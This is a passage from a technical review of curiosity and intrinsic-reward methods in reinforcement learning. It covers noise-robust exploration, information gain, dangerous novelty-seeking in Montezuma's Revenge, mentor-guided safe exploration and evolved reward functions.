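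One test trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image of a 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping reward took about 400 steps to do so, and for part of that time it was higher for the random pairs than for the predictable ones.

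The researchers then measured exploration in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. Their agent visited 1,434 states when a wall in the middle room showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced its view with a random photograph. Both were the highest counts of any method tested. In the maze without noise, the agent came just behind a method that reached 1,276 states by rewarding those far from the ones already visited in the same run.

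A test in Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, shows more clearly what an agent can lose by resisting noise. The agent could freeze the car and receive random numbers as its observation. The table gives the percentage of 100 combinations of position and speed that the agent visited, averaged over five runs. "Ensemble disagreement" rewards the agent when several models make different predictions.

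| Intrinsic reward | No noise | Noise on command | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| Features designed by Pathak and colleagues | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |

Learning Progress Monitoring held up best under noise, but two of these methods explored considerably more without it. Its lead over ensemble disagreement in the noisy version is also small compared with the variation between its own runs. Aleatoric mapping was almost unaffected by self-triggered noise in its inventors' mazes but lost 60% of its coverage when another group tested it in a different environment, which is a reason for caution about all such comparisons.

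In Atari games where the agent could call up the same photographs, Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. In Space Invaders, its score fell by 3.9% with the noise added, while the score of the method that had been best without noise fell to zero. Even so, Hou and colleagues describe robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem.

### Information about how the world works

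All these rewards approximate expected information gain, which has an exact definition. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an ideal agent that assigns a probability to every hypothesis in some set about how the world behaves, and chooses actions to maximise the information it expects to gain about which hypothesis is true.

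Suppose such an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It expects the next toss to come up heads with probability 0.75, an uncertainty of 0.81 bits. On average, half a bit of that would remain even if the agent knew which kind of coin it had, because a fair coin is unpredictable, so the toss is worth 0.31 bits to the agent. If tails comes up, the agent knows the coin is fair and every later toss is worth nothing. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent does not mistake noise for information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it does not take.

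No computer can run the most general version of this agent, which considers every computable world. The ideal agent would also pursue trivia. The information it can expect to gain is limited only by its initial uncertainty, which is one bit for the coin. For a library of a million unrelated yes-or-no facts, each as likely to be true as false, the limit is a million bits, and the agent values every bit equally.

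*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximation called Conditional Information Gain. The agent trains five networks on the same data, with different random starting weights, to predict what happens next, and it is rewarded when their forecasts differ. For a fair coin, all five eventually forecast 0.5. These forecasts miss the outcome of every toss, but they agree with one another, so the agent gets no reward. In an unexplored room, the forecasts differ because the networks have too little data about it.

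Plan2Explore, an earlier method, already paid for this disagreement. Joseph and colleagues noticed that it pays in full for the same gap in knowledge every time the agent comes across it. Their agent plans by imagining sequences of 15 steps, and Plan2Explore's reward could lead it to plan 15 visits to one puzzling corner. Conditional Information Gain subtracts what the earlier steps in the plan would already have revealed:

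r_t = log ( K_tt + σ²d − kᵀ K̃⁻¹ k )

K_tt is the disagreement at step t. The term σ²d, where d is the number of values in each forecast, estimates the noise in the world and keeps small disagreements from mattering much. The vector k measures how closely the disagreement at this step matches the disagreement at earlier steps, and K̃ describes how the earlier steps relate to one another.

Suppose a plan has two steps, each with a disagreement of 1, and the noise term is 0.1. If the steps concern unrelated things, k is 0 and the reward for each step is log 1.1, or about 0.10. If they concern exactly the same thing, the reward for the second step is log(1.1 − 1/1.1), or about −1.66, which is close to the minimum of log 0.1 ≈ −2.30. The agent therefore gets more reward by planning to go somewhere else.

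The researchers tested the reward on twelve tasks, giving the agent no task reward. Five of the tasks included noise that the agent could trigger. In two of the grid mazes, for example, a "drop" action with no other use recoloured the floor at random. In the three noisy grid mazes, five of the seven methods, including random network distillation and the features of Pathak and colleagues, almost never reached the goal. Only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore kept succeeding, and Conditional Information Gain did better in all three. Across the twelve tasks, its estimated probability of outscoring any given rival on a randomly chosen task was more than 0.79.

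Both successful methods use disagreement among networks, and most of their resistance to noise evidently comes from this. The methods are immune only once the networks have seen enough noise to agree about it, although Joseph and colleagues call them immune by construction. In a maze for a four-legged robot, Plan2Explore covered less of the maze when the agent could change the colour of the walls than it did without this noise. Jarrett and colleagues mention the opposite problem, in which large networks agree too early and the curiosity signal fades before the agent has learned anything. Joseph and colleagues have tested their method only on short imagined plans, and the computation required grows with the cube of the plan's length.

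Rewards that sound similar to information gain can behave quite differently. Viteri and colleagues found that common intrinsic objectives can be poor at acquiring information. In Joseph and colleagues' grid mazes, two methods that reward variety in the states visited produced the most varied visits, but one of them had among the fewest successes on every task. The other had about twice as many successes as Conditional Information Gain in one quiet maze but almost none in the noisy version, although its visits were still the most varied of any method.

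### The empty room

Prediction-error curiosity leads agents into noise because it rewards surprise. Reversing its sign would reward an agent for avoiding surprise. With natural logarithms, the agent would receive an average penalty of 0.69 for each toss of a fair coin and no penalty in a bare room where nothing ever changes. No other place can do better than the room, so the agent would go in and stay there.

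Friston's theory of the brain holds that animals minimise surprise, which raises the objection that they should stay in a dark, empty room. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) replies that surprise depends on what an animal expects. An animal built to expect food and light would find the room increasingly surprising as it grew hungry. This reply builds the animal's needs into its expectations, so an artificial agent without such expectations could still minimise surprise by staying in the room.

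### What remains after the noise is gone

As of 2026, several curiosity rewards keep working when an agent can produce noise at will, whereas most earlier ones failed. The evidence comes mainly from small mazes, Atari games and simulated robots. In nearly every case, the researchers who invented the method also designed the noise, and they usually attached it to an action with no other use. Noise that is a side effect of useful actions has had much less testing. In one of the button puzzles in Joseph and colleagues' study, the robot changed colour whenever it pressed the centre button, which it also needed for the puzzle. The noise did less damage there, and a method that had collapsed in the noisy grid mazes performed best, though the researchers could not explain why it did.

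Removing a noise trap can lower an agent's score, as happened in Bank Heist, an Atari game about robbing banks in a maze. Banks reappear in random places whenever the player leaves and re-enters the maze, and the dynamite is hard to predict. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with prediction-error curiosity kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. It scored well by accident, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. When they subtracted the predicted noise from its curiosity signal, the agent explored more of the maze but scored poorly. Jarrett and colleagues reported the reverse in the same game, with the trapped agent scoring badly and the noise-resistant one scoring far higher. The two groups used different agents, but together their results give reason to doubt that the score measures exploration or that more exploration raises the score.

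None of the formulas in this section includes the outer objective. They estimate how much the agent has learned or could learn, regardless of whether the information is about a passing tune or the location of the exit. Adding task reward does not change this, because a fixed weight β applies to all information alike. An agent perfectly immune to noise could stand at the tune machine indefinitely, making real progress on every tune, and never look for the exit.

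## Novelty-seeking agents in dangerous states

Novelty can attract an agent to places where it is likely to die, whereas a noisy television only wastes its time. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes this attraction to danger in an agent that otherwise played Montezuma's Revenge unusually well. The game is a maze of rooms full of deadly obstacles, and the player scores points by collecting objects and opening doors.

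### Dancing with skulls

The agent's intrinsic reward came from random network distillation, the copying method that the grey photographs trapped in Super Mario Bros. If f(x) is the output of the fixed target network for a picture x, and f̂(x) is the output of the predictor network that learns to copy it, the reward is

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor trains only on pictures the agent has seen. It copies the target well on similar pictures and poorly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar a picture is. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mixing 0s with a second digit in varying proportions. The more examples of the second digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. The method would fail if the predictor copied the target perfectly on every possible picture, because nothing would count as new,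 but ordinary training did not produce such a predictor.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In the researchers' comparison of methods, agents with the new bonus averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. The researchers also plotted the bonus over one game in which the agent crossed 17 rooms and picked up a torch. The bonus spiked when the agent picked up an object or was in danger. They matched eight spikes to narrow escapes from enemies and four to the loss of a life.

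Once the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They suggest the agent may do this because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in its past experience. They did not test this explanation or report how often the behaviour occurred.

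The explanation is plausible, though, and a simpler novelty bonus shows how it would work. Suppose a state gives a bonus of 1/√n after n visits. The agent has stood at some spot in a corridor 10,000 times and has been in mid-air over the skull 100 times, so the bonus is 0.01 for the corridor and 0.1 for the jump. The jump's bonus will fall to 0.01 only after 9,900 more successful attempts. If one attempt in ten is fatal, that takes 11,000 attempts, and the agent dies 1,100 times. After each death, it has to travel back to the skull, which adds visits to the corridor. Danger therefore makes an agent slower to get used to a dangerous thing. Unlike the reward from a noisy TV, the novelty eventually runs out, but only if the agent has enough lives.

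The way the agent counted its rewards may explain when the dance began. Task reward counted only until the end of the current game, while intrinsic reward carried on into the next one, so an agent that expected no more task reward from the current game had none to lose by dying.

### Avoiding death because it is boring

To explain why they let intrinsic reward carry on after a game over, Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who is attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If all her future reward vanished at game over, she might be too cautious to try, though she would really lose only the time it takes to replay parts she already knows. In their tests without task reward, agents that counted intrinsic reward across games found more rooms than agents that stopped counting at game over.

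In the large-scale study of the same year, Burda and colleagues withheld the end-of-game signal for a different reason. The signal can give away the task. An agent that receives one point for every time step it stays alive will do well at Breakout without any curiosity, because long games score highly. Without the signal, death was a transition like any other, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death usually was boring, because it returned the agent to the familiar start of the game, so the agents learned to stay alive.

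This caution depended on where the game restarted the player after a death. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the nearest unexplored room is 100 steps from the start, all through familiar territory. Just after a death, the reward in that room is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full value. If the room is only 10 steps from the start, the reward is worth about 90%, so death deters the agent very little. In a game that restarted the player somewhere new each time, dying would be a good way to find novelty.

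In the game, the agent learned to treat death as a delay. When death is permanent, an agent that dies loses all future reward, so it should be far more careful than it was trained to be. Its caution is mistuned, in the sense used for other drives. The agent also cannot correct this by experience, because dying ends its learning.

Designers can restore the signal and count everything after death as zero. This works in a simulator because the agent can die thousands of times and learn from it. It also depends on the reward being positive, since an agent whose rewards are negative will try to end the game as quickly as possible, as Burda and colleagues point out.

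### An agent that must try everything

A better measure of what is worth exploring may not be enough to fix the skull-dancing agent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a result that applies to any agent that meets a certain standard of success, however cleverly it explores.

The standard is called strong asymptotic optimality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a policy is the average reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Let V* be the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. A policy π meets the standard if, in every computable environment,

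V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

where h_t is everything that has happened to the agent before time t. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. The comparison always starts from where the agent is now. An agent at the bottom of an inescapable pit therefore counts as optimal, since no other policy would do any better down there.

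The theorem makes one assumption about the agent's actual environment. This assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would mean almost perfect reward forever. Much of reinforcement learning theory also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake, but the theorem does not.

The paper concludes that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε > 0. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses all such opportunities to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation.

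A hypothetical agent in a corridor receives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping off a ledge in the corridor gives no reward and has a 1% chance of killing the agent. After surviving ten jumps, the agent still cannot rule out a world that is identical except that the eleventh jump brings a reward of 1 per step forever, because a program could simulate that world and everything the agent has seen fits it. An agent that never jumped again would collect 0.5 per step in that world instead of 1, and so would fail the standard. The agent therefore has to jump an eleventh time, and the same argument applies to every later jump. The probability of surviving n jumps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 jumps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

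One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Ignoring noise does not protect a curious agent here. Inq, an agent described in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. It would soon lose interest in a noisy TV, but it is asymptotically optimal, so the theorem still applies to it.

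The result is not necessarily as bad as the word "incapacitated" suggests. The word is meant to describe an agent so restricted that it can no longer harm even itself. But a high enough fence along the ledge would also make jumping inaccessible, and the agent would be no worse off. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long destruction takes.

The theorem does not apply to agents that lack the guarantee. One such agent is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0 for ever, or 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially considers these two cases equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected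 value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again, even if the rewards would have begun at step 150.

This agent does not have to jump off the ledge repeatedly, although unlucky initial beliefs could still lead it to jump once. Random network distillation also lacks a guarantee that covers every computable environment, so the theorem does not explain the dancing with skulls.

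### Leaving exploration to a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two buttons. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by pressing a button, which it can't undo. To choose reliably, it needs information from another source.

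Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee maximises expected reward most of the time, but the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions for a while. There is only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control falls to zero in the long run. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

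In experiments, Mentee moved through a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The proof does not guarantee safety overall, since Mentee can still enter a trap while pursuing reward it wrongly expects.

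Plaut and colleagues use a stricter standard, comparing their agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent permanently. The agent asks for help whenever its situation is unlike those it has seen before. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per step and the frequency of requests for help both approach zero, but the shortfall may do so very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes about 4 million times as many steps.

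Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make novelty count against an action. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L. Steady good rewards gradually convince it that −L will not occur in familiar situations. In a new kind of situation it can't be so sure. If it gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its expected value is at most

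(1 − p)·1 + p·(−L) = 1 − (L + 1)·p

The mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, this happens when p reaches 0.002. The mentor also takes over at random for stretches of exploration, which become rarer over time.

The main safety result is that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short computer program can recognise unless the mentor has already done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the program, so preventing complicated disasters requires an extremely cautious agent. The ideal agent is also impossible to compute, and it avoids harmless novelties along with harmful ones, so it may never achieve things the mentor cannot.

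### Curiosity within a safety limit

A mentor is unnecessary if the agent already knows of somewhere safe to start. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) confines the agent to states it has certified as safe and enlarges this set as it learns. Let l(s′) be a cautious estimate of how safe a known state s′ is, h the lowest acceptable level, and L here the most that safety can change per unit of distance. The agent may add a new state s to the set if

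l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

If the safety estimate is 5, the minimum is 3 and the maximum change, L, is 2 per metre, the agent can add everything within one metre to its safe set. It then remains safe at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number. This guarantee depends on L being right, because if L is too low, there could be a sudden drop within that metre.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a policy that is safe but not very good at the task. Its agent, SOOPER, has a learned model made up of several networks and, like Plan2Explore, measures its uncertainty by how much they disagree. It plans inside this model, where uncertainty adds to the reward and makes unexplored places attractive. Before each action in the real world, it adds the harm done so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm to come, in which the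 same uncertainty counts as extra harm. If the total reaches a fixed limit, the safe policy takes over.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. It stayed within the limit throughout five training runs and ended with about twice the reward of the safe policy. Their proof covers expected harm, so occasional accidents are still possible. It also assumes that the starting policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Training used separate episodes with a reset after each, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

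## Reward functions found by simulated evolution

Engineers designed the intrinsic rewards in the last three sections by hand, but an outer loop can select the reward instead. If curiosity is useful to a learning agent, a search that scores each reward by the outer objective should favour it.

The idea of evolving reward functions goes back to the early 1990s. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether an organism could learn with natural selection as its only feedback. They filled an artificial world with adaptive and non-adaptive organisms. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one.

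*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes this earlier simulation as evolving secondary rewards directly. Its organisms inherited a sense of which situations were promising, whereas Pavlov's dog had to learn by association that the bell was promising. The simulation's comparison of learning alone, evolution alone and the two combined can't show whether the inherited evaluations favoured novelty.

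### The best reward for a given fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the search a precise goal. Take an agent A with a fixed learning algorithm, a set of reward functions it could use, and a distribution P over environments. The agent lives one life in an environment E drawn from P, learns from the reward r, and leaves behind a history h of everything it observed and did. A fitness function F turns this history into a number, such as meals eaten. The optimal reward function is

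r* = arg max_r 𝔼_{E∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r),E⟩} [ F(h) ]

The inner average is over the lives the agent might lead in one environment, and the outer average is over the environments. F covers the agent's whole life, so exploring lowers F unless the agent benefits enough before the end to make up for the time lost.

One candidate for the reward function r rewards the agent only for fitness, for example with a point per meal. The optimal reward function is chosen from a set that includes this candidate, so on average it can never do worse. It can do better, because an agent that learns slowly or sees little may eat more if it also gets reward for something other than eating.

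The guarantee holds only for this agent and this distribution. Selecting for the highest average score can also favor a reward function that leads the agent into a trap within the selection environment. Suppose a search covers ten equally likely mazes, one of which contains a television. A curious agent scores 50 in each of the nine mazes without a television and zero in the tenth, for an average of 45. A more cautious agent scores 44 in all ten. The search selects the curious agent's reward function, even though it fails completely in the maze with the television.

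### Boxes with nothing in them

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested whether such a search would favour play. They put an agent in a 6-by-6 grid with internal walls and a box in each of two corners. The corners varied between environments but stayed the same throughout a life. When the agent opened a box, it stayed half open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step, before the box opened fully and the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal left the agent full for one step and added one to its fitness.

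The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. The search covered 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status, regardless of the agent's location.

In the "constant" condition, closed boxes always held food and a life lasted 10,000 steps. In the "step" condition, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best one that depended only on whether the agent had just eaten.

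| Situation | Constant, best | Constant, meals only | Step, best | Step, meals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
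| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the step condition, the best reward function penalized a hungry agent by 0.01 when it had just opened a box and by 0.05 at all other times, so opening boxes was the best thing the agent could do while they were empty. It learned the way to both boxes, and when food appeared at step 10,000, it started eating at nearly its full rate. The agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn that boxes led to food, so its rate of eating rose gradually.

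If the agent with the best reward function had died at step 10,000, its life would have met the definition of a curiosity trap, because it had spent thousands of steps opening empty boxes and had a fitness of zero. Opening them proved to be good preparation because food appeared in the boxes later. The reward for opening a box does not fade, so if the boxes had stayed empty, the agent would have kept opening them for the rest of its life.

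Baldassarre recommends measuring the value of an intrinsic drive in two phases. The agent first learns without a task, and the researcher then tests what it can do with what it learned. The step condition has this form, but the search selected reward functions based on lifetimes in which food later appeared.

The best reward also made the agent run back and forth to eat from both boxes, whereas the agent rewarded only for meals mostly waited beside one box for it to close. The researchers had chosen the closing probability so that running would yield more meals. An open box took ten steps on average to close, longer than the walk between boxes.

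A liking for boxes could be too strong even in the environment that selected it. Agents with some of the 54,000 rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not take the time to eat.

The experiment shows that a search can select a reward for something that doesn't immediately increase fitness. It is weaker evidence that a period without food leads the search to select a stronger reward for play. Opening one box earned 0.12 more reward than standing hungry beside two closed boxes in the constant condition, but only 0.04 more in the step condition.

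The result also isn't evidence that searches find curiosity. No candidate reward depended on what the agent had seen before or could predict, so none could have rewarded novelty or learning. The researchers made box status an input to the reward, and the search set how much reward each status gave.

Even the reward functions based only on meals produced some exploration. The agent's estimates started near zero, so a small penalty for hunger made every action it had tried look worse than the ones it hadn't. In the constant condition, the best reward function that rewarded meals without penalising hunger did much worse than the best one overall.

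### Thirst, play and sex

In a related experiment, Singh, Lewis and Barto replaced the boxes with a food source and a water source. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. All 3,240 rewards that beat the best meals-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04, and larger and smaller penalties performed worse. Under some rewards that gave water too much weight, the agent was rarely thirsty but did not eat often enough.

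Singh and colleagues conclude from these experiments that intrinsic and task reward differ only in degree. Animals evolve to find rewarding whatever helps them reproduce, and some of these things help more directly than others. Sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. In the simulations, drinking is one step away from eating, while opening an empty box may be thousands of steps away.

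They also point out that exploration seems to be rewarding from the start, without first becoming associated with food. Children begin exploring very soon after birth. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar place than eat, and rats will cross electrified grids to reach new spaces. The chance to explore keeps its appeal without being paired with food, unlike an acquired reward, which loses its power if the food it predicts stops coming.

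Baldassarre draws a sharper distinction between extrinsic motivations, which lead an animal to material resources, and intrinsic ones, which lead it to knowledge and skills. He also separates what a drive is for from how it works. The most typical intrinsic drives measure how much the agent knows or has learned. Visit counts and empowerment help an agent gain knowledge without measuring that knowledge directly.

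The reward for opening boxes would fall into this second group, since it taught the agent a route without measuring what the agent knew. The two views are compatible if Singh and colleagues are describing how directly a reward relates to fitness and Baldassarre is describing what the reward brings the agent. But if the difference is one of degree, an ordinary appetite can fail in a new environment for the same reason that curiosity does. For example, a thirst tuned to scarce water would keep an agent drinking where food was harder to find.

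### Looking for worms

The second experiment by Singh and colleagues did include a form of curiosity in the reward functions it searched. The environment had three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it.

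The reward had two parts:

r = β_F·φ_F + β_c·(1 − 1/c)

The first part rewards eating, since φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise. In the second part, c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating the action immediately gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, and repeating it after ten steps gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The search set both weights and could have made β_c negative, which would have rewarded repetition.

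| Reward | Weight on meals | Weight on unrepeated actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Meals only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life. Its model of the world was based only on what it could currently observe, so it expected food where it had found food before. It could not represent that a corridor was empty because it had just eaten there. A random agent at least kept moving. The agent with the best reward toured the corridors systematically and ate nearly seven times as often as the random agent.

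The search gave variety almost seven times the weight of food. The agent received a reward of 0.89 for taking an action it had last taken ten steps earlier, while a meal added 0.147. This worked because visiting three short corridors in turn soon leads to a worm. If the same grid had opened onto a hundred empty rooms, the agent would probably have visited those too.

This is better evidence than the boxes that curiosity was selected for. The weight on variety could have been zero, but the search made it large. Still, Singh and colleagues chose this feature because they expected exploration to help, and the search included only one other feature. The search only set the sign and size of a drive that people had already defined.

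### Why a limited agent needs a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that rewarding an agent for exactly what its designer wants is right only when the agent can find the best possible behaviour for any goal. If the designer wants worms, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or misunderstands part of its world, may collect more of them when it is rewarded for something else.

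They tested this in the same corridors, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away. Suppose the agent plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away. With a reward only for meals, every plan it considers is worth zero, so it picks an action at random. A reward for actions it has not taken recently gives it a reason to go somewhere new, until the worm is within three steps.

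Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth. With no planning, no reward helped, because the agent always acted at random. At eight or more steps, the reward for meals alone was optimal. In between, the reward for variety helped greatly, at some depths as much as planning two steps further.

They also returned to the version with hidden worms and added an agent that remembered which corridor ends it had checked. That agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The agent without this memory ate 0.075 with the best reward and almost none with the reward for meals. The bonus for variety thus made up for much of the missing memory, though it also caused some unnecessary walking.

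The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues cite, reached a similar conclusion about human preferences. They argue that a creature would do best to care only about its number of descendants if it understood the world perfectly, but that without such understanding it does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex.

The conditions that selected an agent's drive can therefore change even if its environment stays the same. If the agent's planning or memory improves, a bonus that once compensated for a weakness becomes a distraction. An agent that could see every worm and plan eight steps ahead would gain nothing from a reward for variety, and a large one could send it on detours. Sorg and colleagues did not test this, since they never gave a capable planner the reward selected for a weaker one.

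A more cautious search would consider only shaping rewards, which add to the reward without changing which policies are best, so that the ideal behaviour for the reward is also the ideal behaviour for the task. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes one such search, in which a genetic algorithm evolved the weights of shaping rewards for agents learning to capture food.

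But it also removes much of the benefit for a limited agent. The effect of a shaping reward disappears as learning continues, but the worm-hunter needs to keep exploring throughout its life. In the step condition, a shaping reward for opening boxes would help only if its effect lasted until the food arrived.

### Avoiding what the agent cannot model

In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the search could make the agent either attracted or averse to prediction errors. Food appeared alternately in the two right-hand corners of a small grid. The centre was a dark room of two squares, which the agent could not distinguish with its sensor. Its model therefore predicted that an agent entering on one side would sometimes come out on the other.

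When rewarded only for meals, the agent repeatedly went in and out of the same side because its model predicted that it would eventually appear on the far side. The trap came from this bad model combined with a sensible goal, not from curiosity.

The candidate rewards could include a bonus for rarely tried actions and a term for model error. To calculate the error term, the agent kept a running average of its signed errors and squared it. For a fair coin with a forecast of 0.5, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so they nearly cancel. In the dark room, some errors kept the same sign. The term measured how wrong the model was and was largely unaffected by ordinary noise.

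The best reward function had a weight of 0.267 on meals, 0.047 on rarely tried actions and −0.963 on model error. The search had selected an agent that explored enough to build a model and then avoided places where the model predicted poorly. It went around the dark room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for the agent rewarded only for meals.

The selection environment here contained a place the agent could never learn to predict, and going there brought no benefit. The outer loop made the agent avoid that place, which is the opposite of prediction-error curiosity. This result counts against any general claim that searches tend to produce agents attracted to unpredictable things.

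Sorg and colleagues then moved the reward to a different world, where a giant fan replaced the dark room and blew the agent away from the food. In the agent's model, its movement did not depend on where the food was, but in front of the fan it did. The table shows worms eaten per step by the same kind of agent, which learned each world from scratch.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Meals only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
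| Best for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded compromise | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best route that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Each reward worked almost as well in the other world as in its own. Even the rounded compromise, with weights of 0.25, −1 and 0.05, came close to the best possible result in both. This is direct evidence that a reward found by search can still work after a change in how the world works, although Sorg and colleagues call it small and preliminary.

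In both worlds, the agent could reach the food by walking around the one place it modelled badly. If the only path to food led through a dark room, an aversion strong enough to help in these experiments might stop the agent from reaching it.

### A search over curiosity programs

The searches described so far adjusted a few numbers. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) instead searched over short computer programs, working from the hypothesis that curiosity evolved because exploring early in life leads to higher rewards later.

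Each candidate had two parts. The first calculated an intrinsic reward from the current state, the action, the next state and a memory of earlier transitions. The second combined this with the task reward and the agent's age, as a fraction of its lifetime, to produce the only reward the agent received. The search scored each candidate by the task reward the agent collected over its life, or by its performance near the end.

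The programs used a language of building blocks, such as neural networks, lists of recent observations, and modules that found the nearest match to a new observation. Each program could have at most seven modules. The language could express random network distillation, the features designed by Pathak and colleagues, and the disagreement between several networks.

Testing tens of thousands of programs in the hardest environments would have taken decades of computing time. Alet and colleagues removed duplicates and programs whose networks could satisfy their training goal while ignoring the data. They tested the rest first in simple environments that needed little computation, and discarded the failures. They also predicted each program's performance from the modules it contained. The predictions correlated with the real results at only 0.54, but this was enough to find most of the top programs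 after searching half the space.

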